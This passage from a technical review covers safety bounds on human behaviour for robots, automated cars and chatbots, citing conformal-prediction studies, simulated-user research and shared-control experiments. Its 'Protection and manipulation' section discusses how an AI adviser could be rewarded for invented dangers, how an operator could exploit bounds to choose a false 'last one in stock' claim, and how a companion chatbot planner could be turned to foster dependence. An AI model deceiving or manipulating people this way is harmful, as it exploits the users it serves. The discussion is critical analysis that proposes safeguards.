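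The other study simulated a quadcopter flying among five others, with 200 runs per batch, $\kappa$ set to 0.6 and a starting radius of 8 m. The first batch gave a $q$ of about 1.31 m, so the next radius was $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6$, or about 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to about 1.02 m. The reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

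Part of that gain only makes up for the very large starting radius. Calibrating once gave a radius of 1.31 m straight away, but a lower final reward. Every rule in the comparison, including those without the margin, avoided all collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters having been trained to avoid collisions with aircraft that were doing the same. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the margin prevents accidents. The convergence theorem also doesn't explain why the radius settled, since 0.6 is above 1/3.

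The quadcopter study also set its radius by the worst of the five aircraft. If that radius covers each aircraft 90% of the time, the union bound guarantees only that it covers all five at once at least 50% of the time. The measured coverage was much higher.

### Recalibrating without the margin

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternate between deploying a plan and recalibrating, but they make no attempt to bound people's reactions. They adapt the idea of performative prediction, in which a forecast influences the outcome it forecasts. Each new radius is a weighted average of the old one and the measured one:

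$$r' = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,q.$$

When the radius shrinks, this is the same rule as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues', with $\gamma = 1/(1+\kappa)$. A weight of 0.8, which Binny and Dixit used in one of their experiments, corresponds to $\kappa = 0.25$ and also gives a new radius of 1.2 m when $r = 2$ m and $q = 1$ m. The rules differ when the radius has to grow. With $r = 2$ m and $q = 2.4$ m, the average is 2.32 m, which is less than the 2.4 m people already needed under the old plan.

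The process provably converges if the sensitivity of the measured radius to behaviour, multiplied by the sensitivity of behaviour to the radius, is below 1. The coverage guarantee holds only once the process has converged. The process also starts with no allowance for prediction error, so the early rounds should be run in a simulator.

The test used simulated vehicles crossing a circular area, with the same total number of calibration runs for each method. One version also retrained the predictor in every round. The regions were meant to miss at most 15% of positions with two vehicles and 10% with three.

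| Vehicles | Method | Positions missed | Collisions | Goal reached without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Calibrate once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrate | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrate and retrain | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| 3 | Calibrate once | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrate | 11.03% | 1% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrate and retrain | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating only once was much too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes got stuck, and much too optimistic with three. So a designer can't assume they know whether ignoring people's reactions will make a plan too cautious or too optimistic. With three vehicles, recalibration alone fixed most of the coverage problem, but coverage still slightly missed its target and the vehicles reached their goal no more often. Most of the improvement in reaching the goal came with retraining.

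Without the guarantee, errors and collisions can rise in intermediate rounds. In the second round with two vehicles, the recalibrated regions missed 16.6% of positions and 6.5% of runs ended in a collision, before both figures fell again. With three vehicles, Binny and Dixit stopped after four rounds because the radii were barely changing. When they continued, the radii began to oscillate, which they take as a sign that the resting point is unstable.

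### Estimating the shift during the drive

A car that meets an unusual driver can't wait for another batch of data. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tries to correct the region within the encounter. The car compares each vehicle's recent movements with what it had predicted. If the error is larger than calibration would lead it to expect, the car treats the vehicle as an outlier and multiplies its recorded calibration errors by

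$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.2\,e^{-d^2/128}},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the vehicles in metres. The factor is 1.25 at zero distance, about 1.14 at 8 m and almost 1 at 20 m. The program then measures how far the inflated errors differ from the recorded ones, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and enlarges the region until it covers every distribution within that distance.

Prashar tested this in simulated traffic with a coverage target of 80%.

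| Correction | Coverage | Planner's cost | Share of time in a collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 17.79 | 22% |
| Only for outliers | 77% | 15.52 | 16% |
| Worst case, all the time | 93% | 28.2 | 24% |

Always assuming the worst gave the highest coverage but also the worst driving, because the large regions often left no room on the road. Correcting only for outliers worked better, but it still fell short of 80%. Its guarantee depends on the quality of the distance formula, which Prashar describes as heuristic and set by hand. The test also altered the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% to create unusual behaviour, so some of the shift wasn't a reaction to the car. If an uncooperative driver keeps approaching, the region grows just as space runs out.

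### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the margin method to teams of cooperating robots, which calculate their margins by passing messages to neighbours. Each class of robot, such as drones or ground vehicles, has its own margin and sensitivity. The designer has to know a limit on every sensitivity in advance, and also needs a starting margin that remains valid in every round, which the team returns to if no update can satisfy all the requirements. Given both, coverage holds after every update at a chosen confidence level.

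In one simulation, drones and ground vehicles moved in formation around obstacles, with a coverage target of 90% and 300 missions per update. The full method reduced the margins and kept coverage above the target. When Cherenson and Panagou set the sensitivities to zero, coverage fell below the target and more robots hit obstacles after the first update.

For six drones carrying a load, the drones' own control equations give limits of about 0.11 and 0.32 on the sensitivities. Every sensitivity measured in simulation was below its limit. Nobody has equations like these for pedestrians. The formation simulation used values of about 9 and 10 instead. In the formula for a single radius, a $\kappa$ of 10 means each update can move only an eleventh of the way to the measured value.

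The fallback is easier to transfer to people. A designer who doesn't know $\kappa$ can cut the radius in small steps and return to the starting radius after any batch in which too many people leave the region. This limits how many people meet a car with too small a radius, but without a trustworthy $\kappa$, the designer learns that the radius is too small only after some people have met such a car.

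## Bounding what users of a chatbot or AI adviser might do

A car can protect a pedestrian by braking, whatever the pedestrian thinks of the car. A chatbot that gives advice can usually only send another message, so it can prevent harm only through how people react to what it says.

Most of what makes a bound on pedestrians workable is also missing for chatbot users. A designer can list five actions for a pedestrian at the crossing, but someone using a chatbot can reply with any sentence, buy something, walk away, or do something in the kitchen an hour later. Physical limits such as a top speed rule out few of these actions, so the designer can't fall back on them when a model of the person fails. The chatbot may also never observe what the person did.

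### The metal bowl

In the full version of Bajcsy and Fisac's popcorn example, the chatbot also tells the child to cover the bowl with a plate and microwave it for four minutes. The child says thanks and the conversation ends. Whether a different reply would have been safe depends on how the designer assumes the child responds to advice.

| Reply | If the child follows the advice | If the child may ignore or forget it |
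|---|---|---|
| "Use a bowl" | unsafe, because a metal bowl fits the advice | unsafe |
| "Use a microwave-safe bowl, never metal" | safe from sparks | unsafe |
| No recipe | unsafe if the child tries alone | unsafe |

If the bound on a child's actions includes microwaving a metal bowl after every possible chatbot reply, no reply is safe. A robot with no safe move can stop, but a chatbot can't prevent the child from using the microwave by staying silent. The designer therefore has to assume that advice has some effect and make the bound depend on it. One way is to add each proposed message to the information state before computing the bound. The bound then includes microwaving a metal bowl after "use a bowl", but may exclude it after "never use metal" if the designer can rely on the child to remember the warning.

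The chatbot also has to recognise possible harm from the conversation alone. Bajcsy and Fisac showed the popcorn conversation to GPT-4 and asked whether the user might have been harmed. Its answer listed the material of the bowl and plate, trapped steam and a cooking time that might be too long. They offer this as anecdotal evidence that general-purpose models can identify common-sense hazards. But harm is possible in almost any conversation about cooking, so counting every possibility as a failure would rule out nearly all help. The chatbot can't simply wait for a report of harm either, because an injured child might never write back.

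Some failures depend on the user. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a severe allergy, which the AI can learn about if the user mentions it. The AI might have to infer other needs, such as avoiding a topic that distresses someone because of a past trauma.

### Sampling responses from a language model

Bajcsy and Fisac propose using a language model to generate the user actions that nobody can list in advance. The designer describes the assumptions about users in a prompt, and the model produces varied hypothetical responses, including antagonistic ones, to what the AI might say. These responses can help define the bound. A language model is appealing for this because its training covers many details about kitchens, shops and arguments that no engineer would think to write down. Bajcsy and Fisac don't build or test such a bound.

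The sample depends on the probabilities the model assigns, not on how often real children choose metal bowls. If the model gives the metal bowl a probability of 1%, a sample of 200 responses has a 13% chance of missing it. At 0.1%, the chance is 82%. If one child in twenty chooses a metal bowl but the model puts the probability at one in 100,000, even a sample of 10,000 responses would miss it about 90% of the time.

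Asking for variety helps to some extent. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a method for generating simulated people who cover as wide a range as possible, instead of the most typical ones. In a comparison with real personality-questionnaire data, 98.0% of the best generator's simulated people fell within the human range, but together they covered only 62.9% of the human distribution. Questionnaire answers are also much simpler than what people do with a recipe.

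### Estimating what the sample missed

Statisticians can estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the kinds of response that appear exactly once. If there are many, there are probably more kinds that haven't appeared yet. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next response will be of a new kind, and the Good–Turing estimate of it is

$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of responses and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear once. Suppose that in 200 simulated responses, the child uses a glass bowl 130 times, a ceramic one 64 times, and six other containers once each. The estimated missing mass is 3%.

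*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a limit on the error of this estimate. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$|M - \hat{M}| \le \frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

For 200 responses and 95% confidence, the right side is about 0.36, so the formula guarantees only that the true missing mass is below 39%. Getting the limit down to one percentage point takes about 257,000 responses. (The formula has to hold for every possible distribution, so typical errors are smaller.)

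Even a perfect estimate would describe only the language model. The 3% is the probability that the model will produce a new kind of response. A metal bowl adds almost nothing to that probability because the model almost never mentions it, no matter how many children own one.

To learn about people, the designer needs records of what people did. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, combine such records with the missing mass. They developed the method for questions with correct answers, but a designer could adapt it by using the person's real action in place of the correct answer:

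1. Sample responses from the language model, and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Add an option called "everything else", which stands for whatever the sample missed.
3. Score each sampled response as one minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" as two minus the missing mass.
4. Set a threshold from recorded cases, as in ordinary conformal prediction, and keep every option that scores no higher.

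Sampled responses score between 0 and 1 and the catch-all "everything else" scores between 1 and 2, so the catch-all enters the set only when the sampled responses aren't enough. The method stops sampling once another sample would reduce the missing mass by too little. After $N$ samples, that reduction is roughly $2N_2/N^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of kinds of response that have appeared exactly twice.

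As in other conformal methods, the coverage guarantee holds even if the language model is poor, but "everything else" then appears in more of the sets. In a test on school maths problems with 95% coverage, Noorani and colleagues' method included it in 16% of sets, compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods that they adapted for the comparison.

For a chatbot, "everything else" means that the person might do anything, so there may be no safe reply. If the samples miss the person's real action in 20% of conversations, a bound with 95% coverage has to include "everything else" in at least 15% of all conversations. The chatbot could then ask a question, such as what the bowl is made of, and sample again.

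The grouping in step 1 can also hide a danger. Noorani and colleagues use a language model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. If it groups "gets a bowl" with "gets a steel bowl", the only difference that matters here is lost. A safety analysis should group actions by their consequences. Collecting the records is a harder problem, because someone has to find out what people did at home after reading the advice, and a chatbot company seldom can.

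### How simulated users differ from real ones

Researchers already use language models to simulate users when they test AI agents, and two studies from 2026 measured how closely these simulated users match people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with an AI agent, then had 31 language models play customers in the same tasks. On a 100-point similarity scale that combines behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent, groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best language model scored 76.0.

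The simulated customers were mostly too easy to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer every relevant detail and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. These simulators too rarely produce users like a child who writes "done, what now?" without mentioning the bowl.

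Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this on 50 tasks by adding their findings to a simulator's prompt. Some features became more human, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Stronger models may not solve the problem either, since more capable models weren't reliably better simulators outside the GPT series.

Those 451 people were acting out tasks the researchers gave them, so they had no real decision to make. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. The parent paid in 793 of them. For 374 conversations, Chen cut the record at several points and had a language model write the parent's next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages.

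| Customers' messages | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Eventual non-buyers: considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Eventual buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Anyone, after a sales pitch: considering the purchase | 45.3% | 75.2% |

The simulated parent asked about the price where the real one wrote "busy". Telling the simulator it could lose interest corrected the average but made eventual buyers too resistant, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The study covers one service in one culture, and no human checked the classifications.

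These errors are mostly in how often responses occur, so they harm a planner that uses probabilities more than one that uses a set. Simulated non-buyers still resisted 13.5% of the time, so a bound built from 100 samples might well contain a refusal. The designer of a bound needs to know how often a person's real response is missing from a large sample for the same conversation, but neither study measured this. Researchers could measure it with Chen's set-up by drawing 100 messages at each point instead of one.

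A simulator that always writes a next message can't represent a person who leaves, so designers should add "stops replying" and "acts without telling the chatbot" to every bound by hand.

### Advising a simulated driver

In Pandya and colleagues' driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two round obstacles. One language model acts as the driver and chooses how to steer, and a smaller one advises it. The researchers trained the adviser by reinforcement learning, with rewards for keeping the car away from the obstacles and road edges. When used as a safety filter, the adviser gives a sentence of advice only if it predicts that the driver's intended move will lead to failure.

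| Simulated driver | Failed without advice | Failed with advice | Reached the goal without advice | Reached the goal with advice | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 25.4% | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Heeds only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

Advice more than halved the ordinary driver's failures, although in about a tenth of the advised runs the driver neither failed nor arrived. It was much less helpful to the driver who heeded only urgent advice.

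The adviser's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, which Pandya and colleagues took from a controller that knew the car's exact position. The test therefore shows only how well the adviser could word a correct instruction so that the driver would follow it. In another version, where the adviser gave advice at every step, training made little difference for the ordinary driver, who failed in 15.1% of runs with the trained adviser and 16.6% with the untrained model it was based on. For the driver who needed urgency, training reduced failures from 56.7% to 46.5%.

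In a separate test, the language model steered the car itself without such help. Its monitor caught only 56% of the moves its fallback policy couldn't recover from. An adviser that had to find the right manoeuvre by itself would probably do worse than the table suggests.

The adviser also trained against one fixed driver, so its value function is, in simplified form,

$$V(z) = \max_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\ell(s'),\, V(z')\}\big],$$

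where $a$ is the advice, $\ell(s')$ is the car's next distance from failure and $z'$ is the adviser's next information state. The safety game for a predictive action bound would also take a minimum over the driver's allowable actions. Here the driver is just part of the environment, and Pandya and colleagues mention a robust version only in a footnote, for the case in which the adviser is unsure of the true situation.

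A designer who wants the adviser to be safe for both drivers has to judge it by the worse result, a 57.1% failure rate. If the bound also includes a driver who ignores all advice, the adviser has the same problem as the popcorn chatbot, because it can't prevent any failure that this driver would cause alone.

### Planning for several kinds of user

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, do plan against a set of possible users. They consider people who become dependent on a companion chatbot through many replies that each seem harmless. Their model has five stages:

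1. The person uses the chatbot as a tool.
2. They attribute thoughts and feelings to it.
3. They adapt their behaviour to the social role it seems to have.
4. They become emotionally attached to it in daily life.
5. It displaces their human relationships.

Stage 5 is the failure set. The chatbot can't observe the stage directly, so it estimates the stage from cues in the person's messages, such as intimate disclosures. It then chooses among five types of reply, from reinforcing companionship to directing the person towards other people.

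Each user has three candidate models of how replies move them between stages, with parameters within 25% of a central estimate. The chatbot may use a type of reply only if it begins some plan $\rho$ for which

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \Pr\nolimits_\theta\big(\text{no stage 5 in the next 8 turns} \mid \rho\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\Theta$ is the set of candidate models and $\delta$ is the tolerated risk, for example 5%. The same plan has to work for all three models, because any of them might describe the user. The chatbot picks the permitted reply that a neural network estimates will keep open the largest number of safe and useful continuations.

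Each candidate model still gives probabilities, so this is closer to planning with a set of probability distributions than with a set of allowable actions. The 5% also applies to each turn separately and doesn't limit the risk over a whole conversation.

Picano and Niyato ran 600 simulated 30-turn conversations for each setting to compare the planner with a filter that uses the conversation history but checks only one turn ahead. The figures below are for a tolerance of 5%, and helpfulness is based on scores they assigned to the types of reply.

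| Effect of protective replies | Turns planned | Planner: reached stage 5 | Filter: reached stage 5 | Planner: helpfulness | Filter: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 2.67% | 3.33% | 0.670 | 0.675 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.17% | 0.50% | 0.624 | 0.619 |
| Weaker | 2 | 2.67% | 17.83% | 0.625 | 0.629 |
| Weaker | 7 | 0.17% | 9.00% | 0.619 | 0.616 |

When protective replies work well, the chatbot can wait until trouble appears, and the simpler filter does nearly as well as planning ahead. When protective replies are weaker, the chatbot has to act before the person reaches a stage that is hard to leave. Planning ahead then prevents most of the harm while keeping the chatbot about as helpful.

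The simulated users had the same five stages and reacted to the same five types of reply as the planner's models. Some of the numbers used come from real chat logs, including an estimate that a reinforcing reply makes escalation 7.4 times as likely as a neutral one. But Picano and Niyato found no published figure for how often people escalate after a neutral reply, so they chose 6%.

The planner's quick safety check also assumes that the same type of reply is the most protective at every stage and for every candidate model. This excludes a lonely person who feels rejected when the chatbot suggests calling a friend and then clings to the chatbot more. Changing the parameters by 25% doesn't add that person to the set.

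Even with simulated users, the planner's most probable stage was wrong in 44.1% of turns when it used two turns of planning and strong protective replies. In 5.1% of turns, no type of reply passed the check.

Picano and Niyato's test on real messages was much narrower, checking only whether language models could detect the cues. It used 177 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They found 117 by searching for things like declarations of affection and disclosures of loneliness, and picked the other 60 at random. Other language models supplied the reference answers. No real person received a reply chosen by the planner, and Picano and Niyato acknowledge that the planner still needs validation on people followed over time.

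### Protection and manipulation

An adviser keeps people safe by changing what they do, and the same skill can be used against them. Pandya and colleagues' adviser stressed the danger of the obstacle and put its suggested action in capital letters when advising the driver who heeded only urgent advice. The obstacle was real, but the training signal measured only the car's distance from failure, so an invented danger would have earned the same reward if it had changed the driver's actions in the same way.

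Bajcsy and Fisac recognise that better models of how people respond over time could help someone manipulate them. They argue that a safety filter is harder to exploit because it never ranks people's likely responses.

To test this argument, suppose the operator of a shop chatbot is choosing between an honest description of a product and a false claim that it is the last one in stock.

| Message | Customer buys | Customer declines | Customer leaves |
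|---|---|---|---|
| Honest description | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| False claim | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If the bound contains all three actions after either message, it gives the operator no reason to lie, as Bajcsy and Fisac suggest. But if it keeps only actions with a probability of at least 0.1, "buys" appears only after the false claim, so the operator can tell from the set which message sells better. An operator who can vary the threshold can find each action's probability by raising the threshold until that action drops out. If the bound is sampled from a language model, the operator can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each action appears in the responses.

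The argument therefore holds for wide sets built without probabilities, such as those based on fixed rules. It is much weaker for the language-model sampling that Bajcsy and Fisac propose for conversation, and it doesn't apply to Picano and Niyato's planner, which needs probabilities throughout.

The safety game also works for any failure set. If the operator defines failure as "the customer leaves without paying", the planner will search for messages after which every allowable action ends in a sale. Such messages would work on every customer whose actions stay within the set, not just the average customer. An operator could similarly adapt the companion planner to keep users attached by reversing the order of the five stages.

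Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. Chen's simulated customers showed far more interest in sales pitches than real customers did, so an adviser trained on similar simulators could learn to pressure people. Real people may respond by leaving, and then they no longer receive the adviser's warnings.

A designer can reduce these risks by treating any false statement as a failure, even if it prevents harm. They can also require that a dangerous action be excluded from the bound only because the person has received and understood accurate information, never because of flattery or false alarm. "Never metal, because it can spark" meets this rule because it is true and the child can still choose any other bowl. The driving adviser could still use capital letters, but only when the car was about to hit something.

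## Choosing how large the bound should be

Adding an action to a predictive action bound can make an AI slower or less helpful, and removing one can leave someone unprotected. To weigh these effects against each other, a designer has to measure both in the same encounters.

Many escapes are harmless, so a count alone doesn't measure safety. The designer also has to record which escapes led to a conflict and how badly each conflict could have hurt the person.

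The basic measure of usefulness is how much longer a trip takes than the same trip when nobody is nearby. The designer should also record how often the safety filter changes the AI's action and by how much, how often the AI asks for help, and how many tasks it abandons. The count of abandoned tasks is needed because a robot that gives up on its hardest trips can have a short average delay. Delays to other people matter too. Barry Brown, who analysed 18 hours of video of Waymo and Tesla cars with colleagues, says in *self driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* (Inside Autonomous Vehicles) that self-driving cars cause traffic jams in San Francisco because they react inappropriately to other road users.

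### A thousand encounters at the crossing

The table compares three designs for the robot at the crossing. Under the watching plan, the robot observes the person for half a second and then sets off unless they are running. The last column is for a hypothetical case where 5% of the people who walk ahead break into a run after one second.

| Design | Conflicts | Total delay | Conflicts if 5% of walkers start to run |
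|---|---|---|---|
| "Run" left out, start at once | about 30 | none | about 60 |
| "Run" included, fixed wait of 3.5 s | none | about 3,500 s | none |
| "Run" included, watch first | none | about 530 s | about 30 |

If people keep to their first action, switching from the fixed wait to the watching plan saves about 2,970 seconds and causes no conflicts. Dropping "run" as well would save only the remaining 530 seconds and cause 30 conflicts, or about 18 seconds saved per conflict. A designer who considers only the fixed wait would calculate 117 seconds per conflict. Designers who haven't looked for a better plan can therefore greatly overestimate how much time keeping an action in the bound adds.

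Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, found a similar saving in simulation. Their robot assumes ordinary behaviour for most of its plan and checks the worst case only when a collision could happen. In 20 trials with three simulated pedestrians, it lost 3.22 seconds on average, compared with 4.95 seconds for a planner that assumed the worst throughout. Neither collided, although 20 trials can't rule out a collision rate of up to about 14%. A simpler robot that assumed ordinary behaviour and slowed down whenever a collision seemed likely lost 3.35 seconds, so most of the saving came from not assuming the worst all the time. Their method considers fewer sequences of human actions, but it still includes dangerous actions when a collision could happen.

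Better planning stops helping when the person gives no useful sign in time. If people may start running at any moment, the robot has to wait for as long as anyone stands 4 m away, and about 50 people in 1,000 stand still. The designer must then accept the abandoned trips, assume that a standing person will remain still for a few seconds, or change the robot. For example, a robot that cleared the crossing in under 2 seconds would be out of the way before any runner arrived.

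### Why cautious robots freeze

The same difficulty arises in crowds, where there may be no plan that is safe against everybody at once. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

At a density of 0.55 people per square metre, each person has about 1.8 m² of floor. If people can move in any direction at 1 m/s, the discs they could reach have the same total area as the floor after about three-quarters of a second. Some floor is still uncovered then because the discs overlap, but the gaps soon close.

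*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot that predicts everyone's path perfectly can still freeze if it doesn't expect anyone to cooperate. People get through a crowd because others shift slightly to let them pass. A robot that treats other people's paths as fixed looks for a gap that would open only once it approached.

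In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot the height of a small child had to travel 6 m through the crowd. Its cooperative planner predicted the paths of the robot and the people together and gave a low probability to any combination in which two of them came close. The robot then followed the path predicted for it in the most likely combination. A comparison planner predicted each person's path separately, as if the robot weren't there.

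A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of somebody, neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the operator had to stop the robot. The comparison planner was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs and the cooperative planner in 19% of 108. A simpler cooperative planner, which assumed a single known goal for each person, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, so modelling cooperation mattered more than predicting goals well. The comparison planner's caution made it more dangerous, because it often crept along the walls to avoid people and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do this safely.

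Another planner moved straight ahead and slowed whenever a collision seemed too likely. It was always safe, but it stopped entirely when the density exceeded 0.55 people per square metre. It then waited for the crowd to thin, so the results contain no runs for it at a higher average density, and comparing only the recorded travel times would miss its worst failures. Robots can also become much less useful well before they stop. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites a threefold drop in performance between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and counts a car creeping across a junction as a milder form of freezing.

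A designer who relies on cooperation has to leave out of the bound people who walk on as if the robot weren't there. The cafeteria results are good evidence that many people make room, but a 19% rate of emergency stops is acceptable only for a slow robot with an operator beside it and would be far too high for a car. When Lo and colleagues drove a robot through a public atrium, some people passed close in front of it without yielding, and a set planner that excludes such people has no protection against them.

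Other designs try to avoid freezing without this assumption. The robot in *Frozone* (2020) identifies pedestrians who might soon box it in and steers away from that area early. The one in *L2B* (2020) addresses people to get them to cooperate by clearing a path.

### Do people take advantage of machines that yield?

A wide bound could also become a bigger drawback if people learned to exploit it. The researcher Adam Millard-Ball, whose argument The Register (2016) reported, compares crossing the road to a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait because a driver might not see them or might not stop, and they lose that reason if they know an automated car will stop. According to Scientific American, pedestrians would likely become bolder and cross even when they don't have right of way.

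There is little direct evidence that this happens. Hulse, in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, notes that researchers have predicted that pedestrians will take more risks around automated vehicles, but that data on how they behave are lacking, particularly from natural settings. In the cafeteria, one customer noticed that the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path, and kept stepping in front of it. Trautman and colleagues called this the "robot dance". The customer was playing with the robot, so this case doesn't show that people will routinely delay a yielding robot to save time.

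*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a virtual-reality study with cars that always yielded, never yielded or responded to what the human driver did. Drivers had better experiences with the responsive car, which is a reason to make yielding depend on the situation. The comparison does not show whether drivers exploited the car that always yielded.

If people learned to exploit the robot at the crossing, the increase in delay would depend on the robot's plan. If the share who run rose from 3% to 20% because they knew the robot would wait, the watching plan's total delay would rise from 530 to 700 seconds per 1,000 encounters. Removing "run" from the bound to recover this time would be dangerous, since many of the 200 runners would be relying on the robot to stop.

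### Asking when the answer would change the plan

A robot that can't tell what somebody wants can sometimes ask, which avoids both guessing and guarding against every possibility. But if it asks too often, it stops being useful. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, present a method called Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), which asks only when the answer would change what the robot does:

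1. A model gives each possible intent a confidence score, and the program keeps those above a threshold.
2. The program works out the best robot action for each remaining intent.
3. If they all lead to the same action, the robot takes it. If they lead to different actions, the robot asks.

For example, a robot sorting a carrot may not know whether the person thinks of a bin as "vegetables" or "produce". If both words refer to the same bin, the robot has no reason to ask.

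In one simulation, a robot car and a car with a simulated driver had to reach opposite ends of a room through five corridors, each wide enough for only one car. The robot didn't know which corridor the driver had picked. Lidard and colleagues used 400 recorded scenarios to set the threshold, allowing an error rate of 15%. They compared RCIP with KnowNo, an earlier method that also uses conformal prediction but doesn't limit how often the robot asks.

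| Method | Succeeded | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% | 27% |
| KnowNo | 87% | 58% |
| Never asks | 59% | 0% |

RCIP succeeded about as often as KnowNo with fewer than half as many requests for help. Many of the remaining requests were due to the model that predicted intents. With a better model, RCIP asked for help in only 4% of runs and still succeeded in 87%.

The gain was much smaller when a real robot arm sorted household objects by a person's unstated rule. RCIP succeeded in 76% of tasks and KnowNo in 75%. RCIP asked for help in 87% of tasks, compared with 98% for KnowNo, but that still doesn't save the person much effort.

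A designer can set separate limits on errors and requests for help, but may not be able to meet both. In the corridor simulation, no setting satisfied both limits once they were tight enough. The designer then has to relax a limit or find a better predictor. In tasks with several steps, errors also weaken the guarantee on requests, because a wrong action can lead to situations unlike those in the calibration data. If the designer calibrates for 15% errors and 20% requests, requests are only guaranteed to stay below 35%, the sum of the two.

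The method assumes that people cooperate, that their intent is on the list, and that they can explain it when asked, with enough time to answer. A household robot can ask which bin to use, but the robot at the crossing can't ask a runner 2 seconds away what they plan to do. A 15% error rate would also be unacceptable where a mistake could injure somebody.

### Intervening earlier and more gently

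When a person and an AI share control, one drawback of caution is how it feels to have one's actions overridden. In the driving experiment in *Safety with Agency*, 83 people raced a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit. Each drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with the assigned assistance and another five without. Twenty-nine had a last-resort filter, which took over completely when the car was about to leave its safe set. Another 29 had a "human-centred" filter, and 25 had no assistance.

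The human-centred filter works like the gentler one on the simulated four-legged robot. It makes the smallest change to the driver's steering, throttle and braking that keeps the estimated safety value from falling too fast. It intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers felt more in control with the human-centred filter and found the drive smoother and more satisfying, so the number of interventions alone would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two filters.

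The human-centred filter also greatly reduced failures compared with no assistance, mostly by keeping cars on the track. It had slightly fewer failures than the last-resort filter, but that difference could be due to chance. Both filters used the same estimate of danger, so the comparison isolates the effect of how they intervened. The comparison doesn't show that drivers would accept gentle corrections outside a game, and the researchers warn that people might come to rely on them.

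Gentler corrections didn't remove the need to choose a bound. The reduction in collisions with other cars was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest this was partly because they hadn't trained the filter against a hostile opponent. Guarding against an opponent who might swerve into the driver's car at any moment would have made overtaking impossible, so they left such moves out. This is a reasonable choice in a race against computer-controlled cars, but on a public road the designer would need evidence that other drivers don't swerve like this.

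### Allowing gentle contact

Some tasks are impossible if every touch counts as a failure. A robot that helps somebody put on a jacket has to keep its gripper within a few centimetres of their arm, and the arm may move. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, changed the failure set instead of the bound. Their robot must either avoid the person or move slowly enough relative to them that a collision would be harmless. They measure the possible impact as

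$$\Omega = \frac{(e+1)\,\lVert v_R - v_H \rVert}{1/m_R + 1/m_H},$$

where $v_R$ and $v_H$ are the velocities of the robot and the person, $m_R$ and $m_H$ are their masses, and $e$ measures how much they bounce apart. If the moving masses are 5 kg and 2 kg and there is no bounce, a limit of 1 allows a speed difference of 0.7 m/s.

The robot learns how the arm responds to its movements and predicts a region the arm should stay within. The robot may enter that region only if it meets the speed condition for every arm velocity it considers possible. In simulations with 15 kinds of human behaviour, this planner never had a harmful collision and reached its goal in significantly fewer steps than one that had to avoid all contact.

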